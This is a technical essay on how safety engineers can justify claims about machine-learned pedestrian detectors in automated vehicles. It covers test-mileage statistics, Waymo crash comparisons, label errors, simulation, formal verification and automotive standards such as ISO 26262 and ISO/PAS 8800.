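Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same case in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Engineers have often cited them for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. They had shown how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was practical. They add that cheap simulation has since made very long test campaigns feasible, but that the doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that checks the results can be trusted. For SMIRK, three million simulated encounters might be feasible, and an assessor would spend much more time examining the simulated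 pedestrians than checking the arithmetic.

Littlewood and Strigini also describe a way to support a very low failure rate in conventional software without counting test results. Careful development and formal proof can give reason to believe that a program has no faults, and a faultless program stays safe however long it runs. This is one of the most useful alternatives to counting, but it is unavailable for learned functions such as perception networks, because everybody expects them to make some errors.

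*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3/p. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that a fleet is slightly better takes much longer. If its true death rate is 20% below the human one, it needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent, the two figures fall to 3.9 million and 161 million miles.

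*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters when a fleet is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's simpler formula for statistical significance would give only 78 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 43% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the result would prove very little. The objection hardly affects the 11 billion miles, over which nearly a hundred deaths would occur, and it doesn't affect the 275 million, which come from an exact formula.

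### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven far enough to test part of their argument. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) appears to be the latest peer-reviewed comparison, and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. It takes its crash data from reports that US regulators require and its mileage from Waymo. The cars' crash rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval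 87% to 99%).

Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint, compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, so it doesn't need company mileage. Its results are consistent with the reductions at intersections, but the mix of crash types can't show whether crashes are rare.

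The evidence on injuries is therefore strong for Waymo's cars in the places where they drive, but 56.7 million miles are too few to judge the death rate. Human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a better than even chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would only have supported an upper limit of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

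More recent figures come from Waymo itself and have not been peer reviewed. According to the newsletter EVwire, Waymo claims more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. Waymo puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies about 48 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. If the expected number is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 82% to 99%, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The mileage would still be too low to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers, because even with no deaths in 220 million miles, the upper limit would be about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

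At more than four million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026. That is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of the cars, whoever caused it. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national death rate may also be the wrong comparison. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so the number of crashes that human drivers would have had also depends heavily on the operational profile, in this case where the fleet drove. Kalra and Paddock add that human drivers don't report all their crashes and that the human death rate has been falling for decades.

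None of these results transfers to another company's cars or to a city with different roads and weather. Waymo leaves Atlanta out of its comparisons by city because it has not driven enough miles there. The results also don't isolate the learned functions, because a fleet's crash rate reflects the whole vehicle and how the company operates it. And the cars drove these miles after release, so the results come too late for a maker that has to justify putting its first car on the road.

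### Adding other knowledge to the count

All the calculations so far treat the system as a black box and use only its test results. Two families of methods try to do better by adding other knowledge.

Reliability models divide the inputs into many small regions, estimate the failure probability in each, and weight it by how often inputs from that region occur. The rain-at-night calculation did this with two regions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses much smaller regions, each containing only slight variations of an image. It measures how often the variations within a region change the network's answer, so a labelled image provides evidence about its whole region. The result is an estimate of the probability that the network misclassifies a randomly chosen input from real use.

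This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the right answer is the same throughout each region, since otherwise nobody knows which outputs are errors. This is usually reasonable for slight variations, but regions that small cover only a tiny part of all possible images. The second is that engineers know how probable each region is. Weather records can show how common rainy nights are, but there is no comparable record for all the images a camera might take. Engineers therefore have to estimate the probabilities from a sample of operational data, and the estimate will leave out rainy nights if the sample does. Dong and colleagues describe testing by operational profile as established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning.

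Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers believed before the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock argues that nobody builds a driverless car without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much test miles add to the confidence those precautions already justify. An engineer who uses ordinary Bayesian statistics to answer it needs a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one.

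Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineer states only a goal g for the failure probability and a degree of confidence q that the system meets it. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. Suppose the team wants to claim that the failure probability is no higher than a limit b, which is less strict than g. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that doesn't has a failure probability just above b. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least:

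q(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [q(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000, an engineer who is 90% confident beforehand that the goal is met needs 830 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence that the limit is met. An engineer who starts at 80% needs 1,731 tests, and one who starts at 50% needs 3,270, more than the 2,995 given by the classical formula. The number also depends on the gap between the goal and the limit. If the engineer's prior confidence concerns only the limit, then g equals b, the terms with n cancel, and no number of successful tests can raise the guaranteed confidence above the prior confidence, q.

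The reduction of more than 2,000 tests therefore comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence. The formula still assumes independent tests, an unchanging model and a test mix that matches real use. The prior confidence must also rest on evidence other than the tests, or the team counts the same results twice. Dong and colleagues propose their reliability model as one source of such prior knowledge, but it depends on its own assumptions about regions and profiles. An engineer might justify the figure for a conventional program by pointing to decades of experience with similar programs developed in the same way. A team building a new pedestrian detector would need some other reason to choose 90% rather than 50%.

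## When a result is valid evidence

The formulas for counting failures use the numbers in the test log, such as 3,000 pedestrians and no misses, and give the same answer whether the log is right or wrong. An assessor therefore has to check whether a result is sound and relevant before doing any arithmetic. A result is sound if the data, tools and procedure behind it were correct, and relevant if it bears on the claim the team wants to support.

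A result can be relevant but unsound. The miss rate is highly relevant, but the measured value is unsound if a script pairs the test images with the wrong label files. A result can also be sound without anyone knowing whether it is relevant. A team may measure without error what share of the network's neurons its tests activated, but nobody may know how that share relates to the risk of hitting pedestrians. Engineers can often check soundness with familiar methods such as audits and repeated runs. To judge relevance, they need to know how the measured quantity relates to dangerous failures, and for learned functions they often don't.

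### From a measurement to a claim

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out what an assessor has to accept when a team offers a measurement as evidence that a model fulfils its safety contract. Slightly simplified, it is this:

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > contract performance

Here s is a sample of inputs, and E turns the sample into a number, such as the share of tests passed. On the right, ρ(G(i, M(i))) is the probability that the model's output meets the guarantees, and the contract performance is the value of that probability the system requires. The team can measure the left side of the arrow but not the right, so it has to argue that the left side implies the right.

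Burton and colleagues divide this argument into four claims. For a pedestrian detector tested on street images, the first claim is that the images can expose the faults that would break the contract, so that a detector that overlooks people behind parked cars fails the test. The second is that the images represent the conditions of use. The third is that meeting the measurement target demonstrably correlates with meeting the required performance. The fourth is that the result extends to the rest of the input domain, including conditions that nobody has yet recognised as a cause of failure.

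A miss on a realistic image in an ordinary test set is direct evidence of a weakness. But the test images probably share the biases of the training images and may lack rare critical cases, and the score doesn't reveal why the detector fails. For example, Burton and colleagues trained a small network on CityPersons, a public set of street images with labelled pedestrians, and looked for channels that respond to the lower half of the body. They found ten that responded in 80% to 85% of cases, but in only 5% to 25% when the lower half was masked. The network had evidently learned to detect legs, which matters if people in the street often stand behind prams or bins, and a count of misses would not have revealed this. But the experiment measured activations, not misses, so it is better evidence of where to test than of an actual weakness.

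They concluded that existing methods provided evidence of only limited value for a safety case, and noted the same lack of consensus that Burton and Herd reported four years later.

### Four levels of uncertainty

Some doubts about a result can also be quantified more fully than others. Burton and Herd apply the first four levels of a hierarchy by the economist Sheila Dow to safety arguments. The examples in the table use invented numbers.

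| Level | What is uncertain | Example from the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because the world varies | A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians misses 7 in one batch of 1,000 and 13 in the next |
| 2 | How strongly the data support a value | After 10 misses in 1,000, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | The 1,000 pedestrians include no wheelchair users, and nobody has checked the labels |
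| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure behind the evidence | Nobody can list the characteristics that make a person hard to detect, so nobody knows what else the test set lacks |

Statistics can deal with levels 1 and 2. Testing ten times as many pedestrians would shrink the interval from 0.5–1.8% to about a third of its width, but if the team collected the new images in the same way, the result would be no more trustworthy, because the images would still include no wheelchair users. At level 3, an engineer can still name the gap and try to fill it. Burton and Herd think that only qualitative judgement remains at level 4, and their example is the incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian.

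They also grade the uncertainty within each level by how much information is available. It is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, severe if there is enough only for a partial one, and worst if there isn't enough for any. An argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels. This explains why a safety case full of narrow confidence intervals can still be weak. But the grading doesn't settle disputes, because two assessors who disagree about whether a test set is complete will probably also disagree about whether their uncertainty is mild.

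### People the labels leave out

A miss rate is highly relevant to the safety of a pedestrian detector, so most doubts about it concern soundness. The labels are an obvious source of doubt, because annotators overlook some of the people in street scenes, and the number they overlook depends on which people are counted.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a standard set of driving images. Annotators marked every person they could find in 1,497 images, and at least 11 people then answered each question about a marked figure, such as whether it was a real human and whether it was standing or walking. The answers gave each figure a probability of being a pedestrian. The original labels for these images contained 896 pedestrians and omitted 683 figures with a probability above 50%. Many of the omitted figures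 were tiny or stood in regions that KITTI marks as "don't care" because it does not label the objects there. Only 42 were at least 40 pixels tall, outside those regions and at least 80% likely to be pedestrians.

Even the strict count is nearly 5% of the 896 original labels, and the share among large figures is probably higher, because the 896 include smaller ones. Under the same strict criteria, another 87 pedestrians had badly fitting boxes. SMIRK's developers found that such boxes can make a correct detection count as an error.

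Other datasets have missing labels too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four datasets and all their object classes. Under strict criteria, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and in Pascal VOC, 3.6% in Cityscapes and 7.3% in COCO. The paper also gives much higher figures, such as 41.5% of visible objects without a label in KITTI, but that figure includes the "don't care" regions. An assessor would have to decide which unlabelled people a car should have detected, which is again a question of relevance.

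The 2026 paper concludes that better labels change detectors' scores but mostly leave their ranking intact. This holds for COCO, where only detectors next to each other in the ranking swapped places, but not for KITTI. There, RT-DETR-L scored highest with the original labels, at 78.5 out of 100, but fell to 27.3 with the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first. This is probably because the detectors trained on KITTI had learned to ignore what its annotators ignored. A team that chose a detector by the original scores would have chosen it partly because it copied the annotators' conventions.

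### A miss rate of 0.1% with 1% of the labels missing

Missing labels matter most when the claimed miss rate is low. Suppose a test set shows 100,000 real pedestrians, and the labels omit 1% of them. The detector misses 99 of the 99,000 labelled pedestrians, so the team reports a miss rate of 0.1%. The test never counts a miss among the other 1,000, so the report would be the same in each of these cases:

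| Unlabelled pedestrians the detector misses | Actual misses | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 1,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 349 | 0.35% |
| 500 | 599 | 0.6% |
| All 1,000 | 1,099 | 1.1% |

The test result is consistent with the claim, but also with a miss rate eleven times higher. A larger test set would not help if it had the same share of missing labels. A perfect score would not help either, because a detector that found all 99,000 labelled pedestrians could still have missed 1% of the real ones.

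The top row is too optimistic, because small, partly hidden or crowded figures are hard for both annotators and detectors. Penquitt and colleagues tested two detectors on 330 pedestrians whom the original KITTI labels had omitted or boxed badly. Even when very uncertain detections were counted, one detector found 260 and the other 186, so they missed 21% and 44%. If a detector missed a similar share of the 1,000 unlabelled pedestrians in the example, its actual miss rate would be about 0.3% to 0.5%.

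The same figures are evidence against the inexpensive remedy of letting a detector search for missing labels and having people check only its suggestions. This finds many errors quickly, but it leaves unlabelled the people whom detectors have trouble finding, and they matter most for the miss rate. When a detector being tested finds an unlabelled pedestrian, the test counts the correct detection as a false alarm. A team that retrains the network to get rid of such false alarms may be teaching it to ignore people.

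More careful labelling helps but still leaves errors. From a sample of 200 images, Penquitt and colleagues estimated that their re-checked labels might still omit about 0.5% of pedestrians, five times the miss rate in the example. Labels of this quality took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box. A team needs at least 3,000 pedestrians to support a claim of a 0.1% miss rate, and labelling that many would take about 190 hours. Quicker versions of the procedure introduced more errors than they removed.

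To confirm a 0.1% miss rate by testing alone, a team would first have to bring the share of pedestrians missing from the labels well below 0.1%. If the labels omit 0.05%, that uses up half of the allowance, and the team needs to test on about 6,000 labelled pedestrians without a miss instead of 3,000. To show that the labels omit no more than 0.05%, the team would also have to audit about 6,000 real pedestrians without finding an omission, using auditors who overlook nobody themselves.

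A team can get around this by using other sources of knowledge. On a test track, for example, it knows how many people are present because it placed them there. This makes the labels far more reliable and the result sounder, but the result is also less relevant because the people are employees or dummies who cross on a schedule.

### Leakage from training into testing

A test set with perfect labels is still unsound if the network was trained on almost the same images. This can easily happen by accident with video. Suppose a team films many approaches to pedestrians and randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. For a typical test frame, there is a 96% chance that the frame just before or just after it is in the training set. Adjacent frames are nearly identical, so the detector can do well by memorizing the people in the training data, and the test no longer measures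 how well it detects people it wasn't trained on.

Splitting by recording removes this problem but leaves subtler ones, such as the same person appearing in two recordings. SMIRK's developers split their data by person for that reason. Testing a retrained network on the old test images is also a form of leakage.

An assessor may be unable to check that the test data was kept out of training. Many teams start from a network that someone else trained on large public collections, and they may not know whether those collections included their test images. Burton and Herd see an advantage in public datasets, because many people have scrutinised them, but they would still require arguments that the labels are accurate and that the images represent the target domain. Publishing a dataset helps people find label errors, but it also makes it more likely that test images end up in the training data.

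### Simulated streets

Simulation solves most of the labelling problem because the simulator records where every person is, and its developers can include dangerous scenes that nobody could stage. Relevance then depends on fidelity, which is how closely the detector's response to simulated images matches its response to real ones. Burton and Herd warn that synthetic images may differ from real ones in appearance and in how often each situation occurs, and that this may hide triggering conditions. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that exposes a weakness of the function, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. If the simulator does not model glare, no number of simulated encounters will reveal a weakness to it.

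How realistic a simulator looks to people is a poor test of its fidelity. A network may rely on textures or edges that people don't notice, so convincing images can be easier or harder for it than real ones. A better test is to reproduce real encounters in the simulator and compare the results. Suppose a detector misses 20 people in 1,000 encounters on a test track and 20 in the simulated copies. The miss rates agree, but if only two of the missed people are the same, the simulator barely predicts which encounters are dangerous. It might still give a rough overall miss rate under conditions like those on the track, but it would be a bad tool for finding triggering conditions. If 18 of the 20 were the same, a team could use the simulator for both purposes with some confidence, at least for the kinds of encounter compared.

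That restriction is hard to avoid because teams most want simulation for scenes they cannot reproduce in reality, such as a child running out in front of a fast car. They have little real data to compare the simulation with, so they have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for adults crossing slowly is also accurate for the child.

A similar difficulty arises when the test runs on a different computer from the one in the car. Engineers often test a network on a powerful machine and then shrink it to fit the car's processor, by removing connections or storing numbers with fewer digits. Burton and Herd therefore include a separate claim that performance measured during development represents performance on the target hardware. Lenses and image filters can differ too, as the 2019 paper noted. These gaps are easier to close than those between a simulated street and a real one, because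 the team can run the same images through both versions of the network and count the differences.

### Coverage of the network and of the conditions

Neuron coverage counts how many neurons, or patterns of neurons, a test set activates. Researchers have tried it as a substitute for structural code coverage. An engineer can compute it exactly, so soundness is hardly an issue. Using it as safety evidence assumes that a test set with higher coverage exposes more of the detector's faults.

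Researchers have not established this link well enough for engineers to agree on a measure. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) finds that no approach to the structural coverage of learned components is universally accepted, and cites work from 2020 and 2024 in support. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts and testing each. This would help with coverage of the requirements, but they don't think it would solve the problem of structural coverage. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) reports that researchers have proposed many measures of test data quality, such as neuron activation patterns, but that there is still no indication of how using them helps to find or reduce defects. It also reports that there is no generally accepted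 definition of adequate test data.

Sahu and Carlan propose judging test data by its effect on a component's score. An engineer uses a coverage measure to find gaps in the test set, adds images to fill them, and checks whether the component does worse on the enlarged set. If it does, the new images have exposed a weakness. Sahu and Carlan tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway tracks in images, and both scored lower.

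Connecting a coverage measure to actual failures is more useful than measuring coverage for its own sake. But a lower score shows only that the added images were harder for the network. To show that the coverage measure helped, one would have to compare these images with the same number chosen at random or by an experienced tester. The score would also fall if the new images were mislabelled or came from outside the operational design domain, so someone has to look at the failures before calling them defects.

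Measures that count combinations of conditions are easier to interpret, because an engineer can see which images are missing, such as pedestrians in rain at night. But they treat all combinations alike. Sahu and Carlan give the example of a measure that requires images with sun, snow and a rainbow. Engineers would have to weigh that requirement against how often such scenes occur and how hard they are to collect. A team could put a lot of effort into collecting these images and raise its coverage without making anybody safer. These measures also cover only the conditions that somebody has listed.

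### What a proof covers

Formal verification offers the most certain results of any method discussed here, within narrow limits. It usually tests local robustness, which means that the network's output for a chosen image stays the same when every pixel can change by up to a small amount. Some tools translate the whole network into a set of constraints and search them for a counterexample. Others use abstract interpretation, which passes all the altered images through the network at once, approximated by a simplified shape that is slightly too large. If the output is right for the whole shape, it is right for every image inside it. If not, the network may have a real problem, or the shape may have been too coarse.

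A successful proof covers more images than anyone could test, but all of them look nearly identical to the image the engineer picked. Burton and colleagues examined an early method of this kind and accepted its results as sound within the chosen region. However, they found that the results depended greatly on the choice of starting images, and they saw no clear way to extend the results to the whole input domain. It was also unclear how the size of the allowed change related to the required performance.

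Robustness is also different from correctness. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, a proof of robustness means that it misses the same pedestrian in every slightly altered version. The proof supports safety only where the original output was right, and checking that requires labels.

Proof works much better for some aircraft functions. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and engineers have trained networks to reproduce its lookup tables, which list what to do in each situation. The networks take a handful of numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give ten billion combinations, which a computer can check one by one. A tool that checks whole ranges of values at once needs far fewer steps. By contrast, the number of possible 100-by-100-pixel grey images,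 with the usual 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits.

Input size is only half of the explanation. The other half is whether engineers can state the property to prove. They can for ACAS Xu, because its tables give the right output. A pedestrian detector has no such table, so engineers would have no property to prove even if a tool could handle every possible street image. A proof that ACAS Xu's network matches the tables doesn't show that the tables are right or that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly, but engineers can investigate both by conventional means.

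### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

Some systems, such as SMIRK, include a second component that checks whether an input resembles the training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. In a safety case, it supports the claim that the system will detect inputs unlike its training data and, for example, hand over to the driver. The usual test mixes familiar images with images the team considers unfamiliar and measures how many of each kind the component flags.

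Burton and Herd use this as one of their main examples of evidence that is hard to make convincing. To test the component, the team needs a precise definition of "unfamiliar", but it has no complete description of what is familiar. Truly unfamiliar inputs are rare in use, so most test images are hand-picked substitutes. A component that flags 95% of cartoons and X-rays may flag a much smaller share of mobility scooters.

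A more serious doubt is whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones that cause misses. A detector might cope well with an odd-looking snowy street but overlook a man in a dark coat on an ordinary one. Suppose it misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, each in a separate image, and the second component flags 300 of those images. If 80 of the 100 misses are among the flagged images, the warnings are valuable. If only three are, a flagged image is no more likely to contain a miss than any other, and the warnings are useless for detecting failures. The component could have an excellent score on cartoons in either case.

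Burton and Herd recommend experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs occur in the operating environment and how often they lead to wrong outputs. A team can run such experiments with failures it already knows about, but they can't show that the component will flag a new kind of failure, which is what the team wants it to do.

### Which methods are ready to use

A two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), assessed these methods for aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversaw the project to find practical ways of meeting its requirements for learned components, and used early findings in its own guidance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology institute LNE and the company Numalis carried out the work. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues present the results in *MLEAP* (2024), with a disclaimer that the views are their own and not EASA's.

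The methods were tried on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, spotting damage on parked aircraft, and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu). None of these involves recognising people from a moving vehicle. Only damage inspection uses cameras, and it assists a human inspector. Methods that performed poorly in these settings are unlikely to do better on the road.

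The project found no mature method for evaluating the completeness and representativeness of data. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, but no tool it tested could isolate even a few of them. All the methods gave fuzzy information that experts had to analyze carefully, though the project still considered them useful for structuring an assessment.

It also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data its developers have already used. The bounds could be precise enough to be useful for networks of moderate size, but they were inconclusive for deep networks, the kind that most camera systems use.

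Galibert and colleagues compared three families of methods for evaluating robustness and stability. They consider statistical testing the easiest to set up and suitable for most of the properties they list, but there are too many possible inputs to sample exhaustively, and few tools deal with problems in the data. Formal methods give stronger guarantees, but most of the results are local, except where a network has few enough inputs for a global proof. In 2024, most of the tools for formal methods were still academic, with a few industrial ones emerging. Field trials and expert review of outputs are the most practical, but they allow less confidence, and the project would consider them for low-criticality applications.

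These ratings are the project's own judgement, which it calls an a priori assessment, so they don't measure how many dangerous faults each method would find. They also predate the latest tools, though the National Academies took a similarly cautious view of formal methods in 2025. The project recommends combining methods because none is sufficient alone.

### Why the results do not add up

Combining methods is sensible, but it is unclear what the results show when taken together. Suppose a team reports a miss rate of 0.1% on its test set, 98% neuron coverage, proofs of robustness for 900 out of 1,000 images, and a monitor that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs. These results have no common unit. Even averaging the three percentages would be meaningless, because the miss rate is a share of pedestrians, the coverage is a share of neurons, and the monitor's rate is a share of unusual images that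 the team picked itself.

Two results can be added if both are failure probabilities for separate parts of the same domain and somebody knows how often each part occurs. Miss rates by day and by night meet this condition. Robustness proofs do not, because hardly any future image from a car will fall inside one of the 900 regions. Dong and colleagues' reliability model would weight such regions by how often they occur, which is hard to estimate for camera images.

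The results also share weaknesses. The team probably used the same recordings to count misses, measure coverage and choose the images for its proofs, and it trained the monitor on images from the same source. If those recordings contain no wheelchair users, all four results can look excellent even if the detector misses every wheelchair user. An assessor who treats the results as four independent reasons for confidence is counting some of the same evidence four times. How much a shared weakness should lower confidence depends on the structure of the argument as well as the results.

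Burton and colleagues give a formula for combining evidence, in which the required performance follows if every measurement reaches its target. The formula doesn't let a team make up for a poor miss rate with high coverage. The team still has to justify the implication by showing that meeting all the targets together is enough, and there is no generally accepted way to show this for a pedestrian detector.

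## The reasoning that standards and regulations prescribe

Most safety teams never have to show from first principles that their evidence is enough. They follow a standard, and an assessor who is satisfied that they followed it accepts the conclusion that compliance is supposed to support. The reasoning runs like this:

*The team carried out the required activities with the required rigour. Functions developed in this way rarely fail dangerously. So the remaining risk of this function is acceptable.*

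An assessor can check from the project's records that the team did the work the standard requires. But no single project tests the general claim that functions developed this way rarely fail. The experts who wrote the standard vouch for that claim, based on what happened to earlier systems. If it is false for some kind of function, a team can comply perfectly without it following that the function will rarely fail.

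### Integrity levels and tables of methods

This reasoning is most developed in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, whose current edition dates from 2018. *Functional safety* means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), published by MISRA, a body that writes guidelines for vehicle software, notes that ISO 26262 also requires a safety case argument.

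Engineers first rate a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 to E4 according to how often the dangerous situation occurs, and controllability from C0 to C3 according to how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm. A table in the standard then gives an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

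Suppose a team is rating a case of ghost braking in which another car hits the braking car from behind. The team decides that the injuries would be severe but probably survivable (S2), that another car follows closely for more than a tenth of driving time (E4), and that hardly anyone could prevent the collision (C3). The sum is 9, so the hazard gets level C. A team that expected deaths would rate it D, and a team that expected close following to be less common would rate it B. The level therefore depends on the team's judgement, even before anyone has chosen a method.

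The level determines how strongly the standard recommends each method. In the table below, "++" means highly recommended, "+" recommended, and "o" no recommendation for or against. The last column adds what each method would contribute for a pedestrian detector's neural network.

| Method for software | A | B | C | D | Applied to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of design and code | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Finds mistakes in the program that runs the network, but none in the weights |
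| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | The same |
| Tests derived from requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Possible, but the requirements are incomplete |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Nearly complete after one image |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | + | + | + | ++ | The network has hardly any conditions to vary |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + | Covers small pixel changes around chosen images |

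Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a car brakes only when the time to collision is short *and* the detection is plausible, testers have to show that changing either condition alone can change whether the car brakes.

Even for conventional software, a team can leave out a method the tables recommend or use one they don't list, provided it gives a rationale. For random hardware failures, the standard sets a numerical target, which at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. It sets no such target for software and relies instead on the rigour of the work.

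ISO 26262 also lets a team require less of the network by dividing a safety requirement between two elements, if they are sufficiently independent. One of them can sometimes carry the whole integrity level. For ghost braking, a short hand-written program could limit how hard and how long the car brakes, and engineers could develop that program to level D using familiar methods. This doesn't work for missed pedestrians, because no hand-written program can recognise the person the network has missed. A radar might detect that something is there, but the team would then need evidence that the radar and the network don't fail together.

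### What the track record supports

There are good reasons to trust the inference for conventional software. Each method in the table targets a kind of mistake that engineers understand. Inspection finds misread requirements, static analysis finds variables that the program reads before setting them, and coverage finds untested code. Engineers have also used such methods for decades in cars, trains and aircraft, investigating the failures and revising the standards in response.

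The tables have weaker support than their layout suggests. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid, a software safety specialist at the University of York, argued that standards are based on a generally invalid assumption that the recommended processes lead to software with an appropriate failure rate. He wanted evidence about the software itself. Nobody has assigned projects at random to level B or level D methods and counted the accidents. Companies that follow the strictest standards also tend to employ experienced safety engineers and design systems conservatively, so a good safety record may be due as much to the engineers and designs as to the methods.

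The record of conventional practice is also uneven. Methods such as code inspection and coverage measurement are good at showing that a program matches its requirements, but much worse at showing that the requirements are right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Learned functions move most of the difficulty from the program to the requirements, where conventional practice has its weakest record.

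Some of the support does carry over, because hazard analysis, version control, independent review and change management help with any technology. A team that records which images it used for each version of the network is less likely to test on its training data. These practices make the evidence more likely to be sound, but they don't show how often the detector misses people. There is no body of past systems from which anyone could conclude that a network developed with a given set of activities will miss fewer than one pedestrian in 500.

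Another limitation of ISO 26262 is that functional safety, in the standard's sense, covers only accidents caused by malfunctions. A network can fail to detect a man in a dark coat while running exactly as designed on hardware that works perfectly, and functional safety doesn't cover the resulting accident.

### From graded methods to acceptance criteria

ISO 21448 is intended to address accidents of that kind. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard as targeting "the safety of the intended functionality" under performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

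The standard classifies the situations a vehicle may meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions, test the system in known hazardous situations, and improve it or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. They must also search for unknown hazardous situations, for instance by driving long distances or generating random scenarios. For SMIRK, a pedestrian against low sun would be a known situation if somebody had recorded it. The unknown situations would include a dog that the detector misclassifies as a crawling child, because the tests for false alarms used only geometric shapes.

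The team decides when to stop searching by setting an acceptance criterion and deriving validation targets from it, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of event. ISO 21448 therefore requires a measure of success, which ISO 26262 does not. But the manufacturer chooses the value, and the standard lists possible methods without grading them by integrity level. A team that picks a lenient criterion and a convenient method can comply if its assessor accepts the reasons.

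ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage datasets through their own life cycle, analyse what might cause the component to perform badly, and build an assurance argument. This process fills one of the gaps that existed in 2023, when Burton and Herd wrote that the relevant standards were still in development, but each project must still choose its own metrics and target values. ISO/PAS 8800 is also a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

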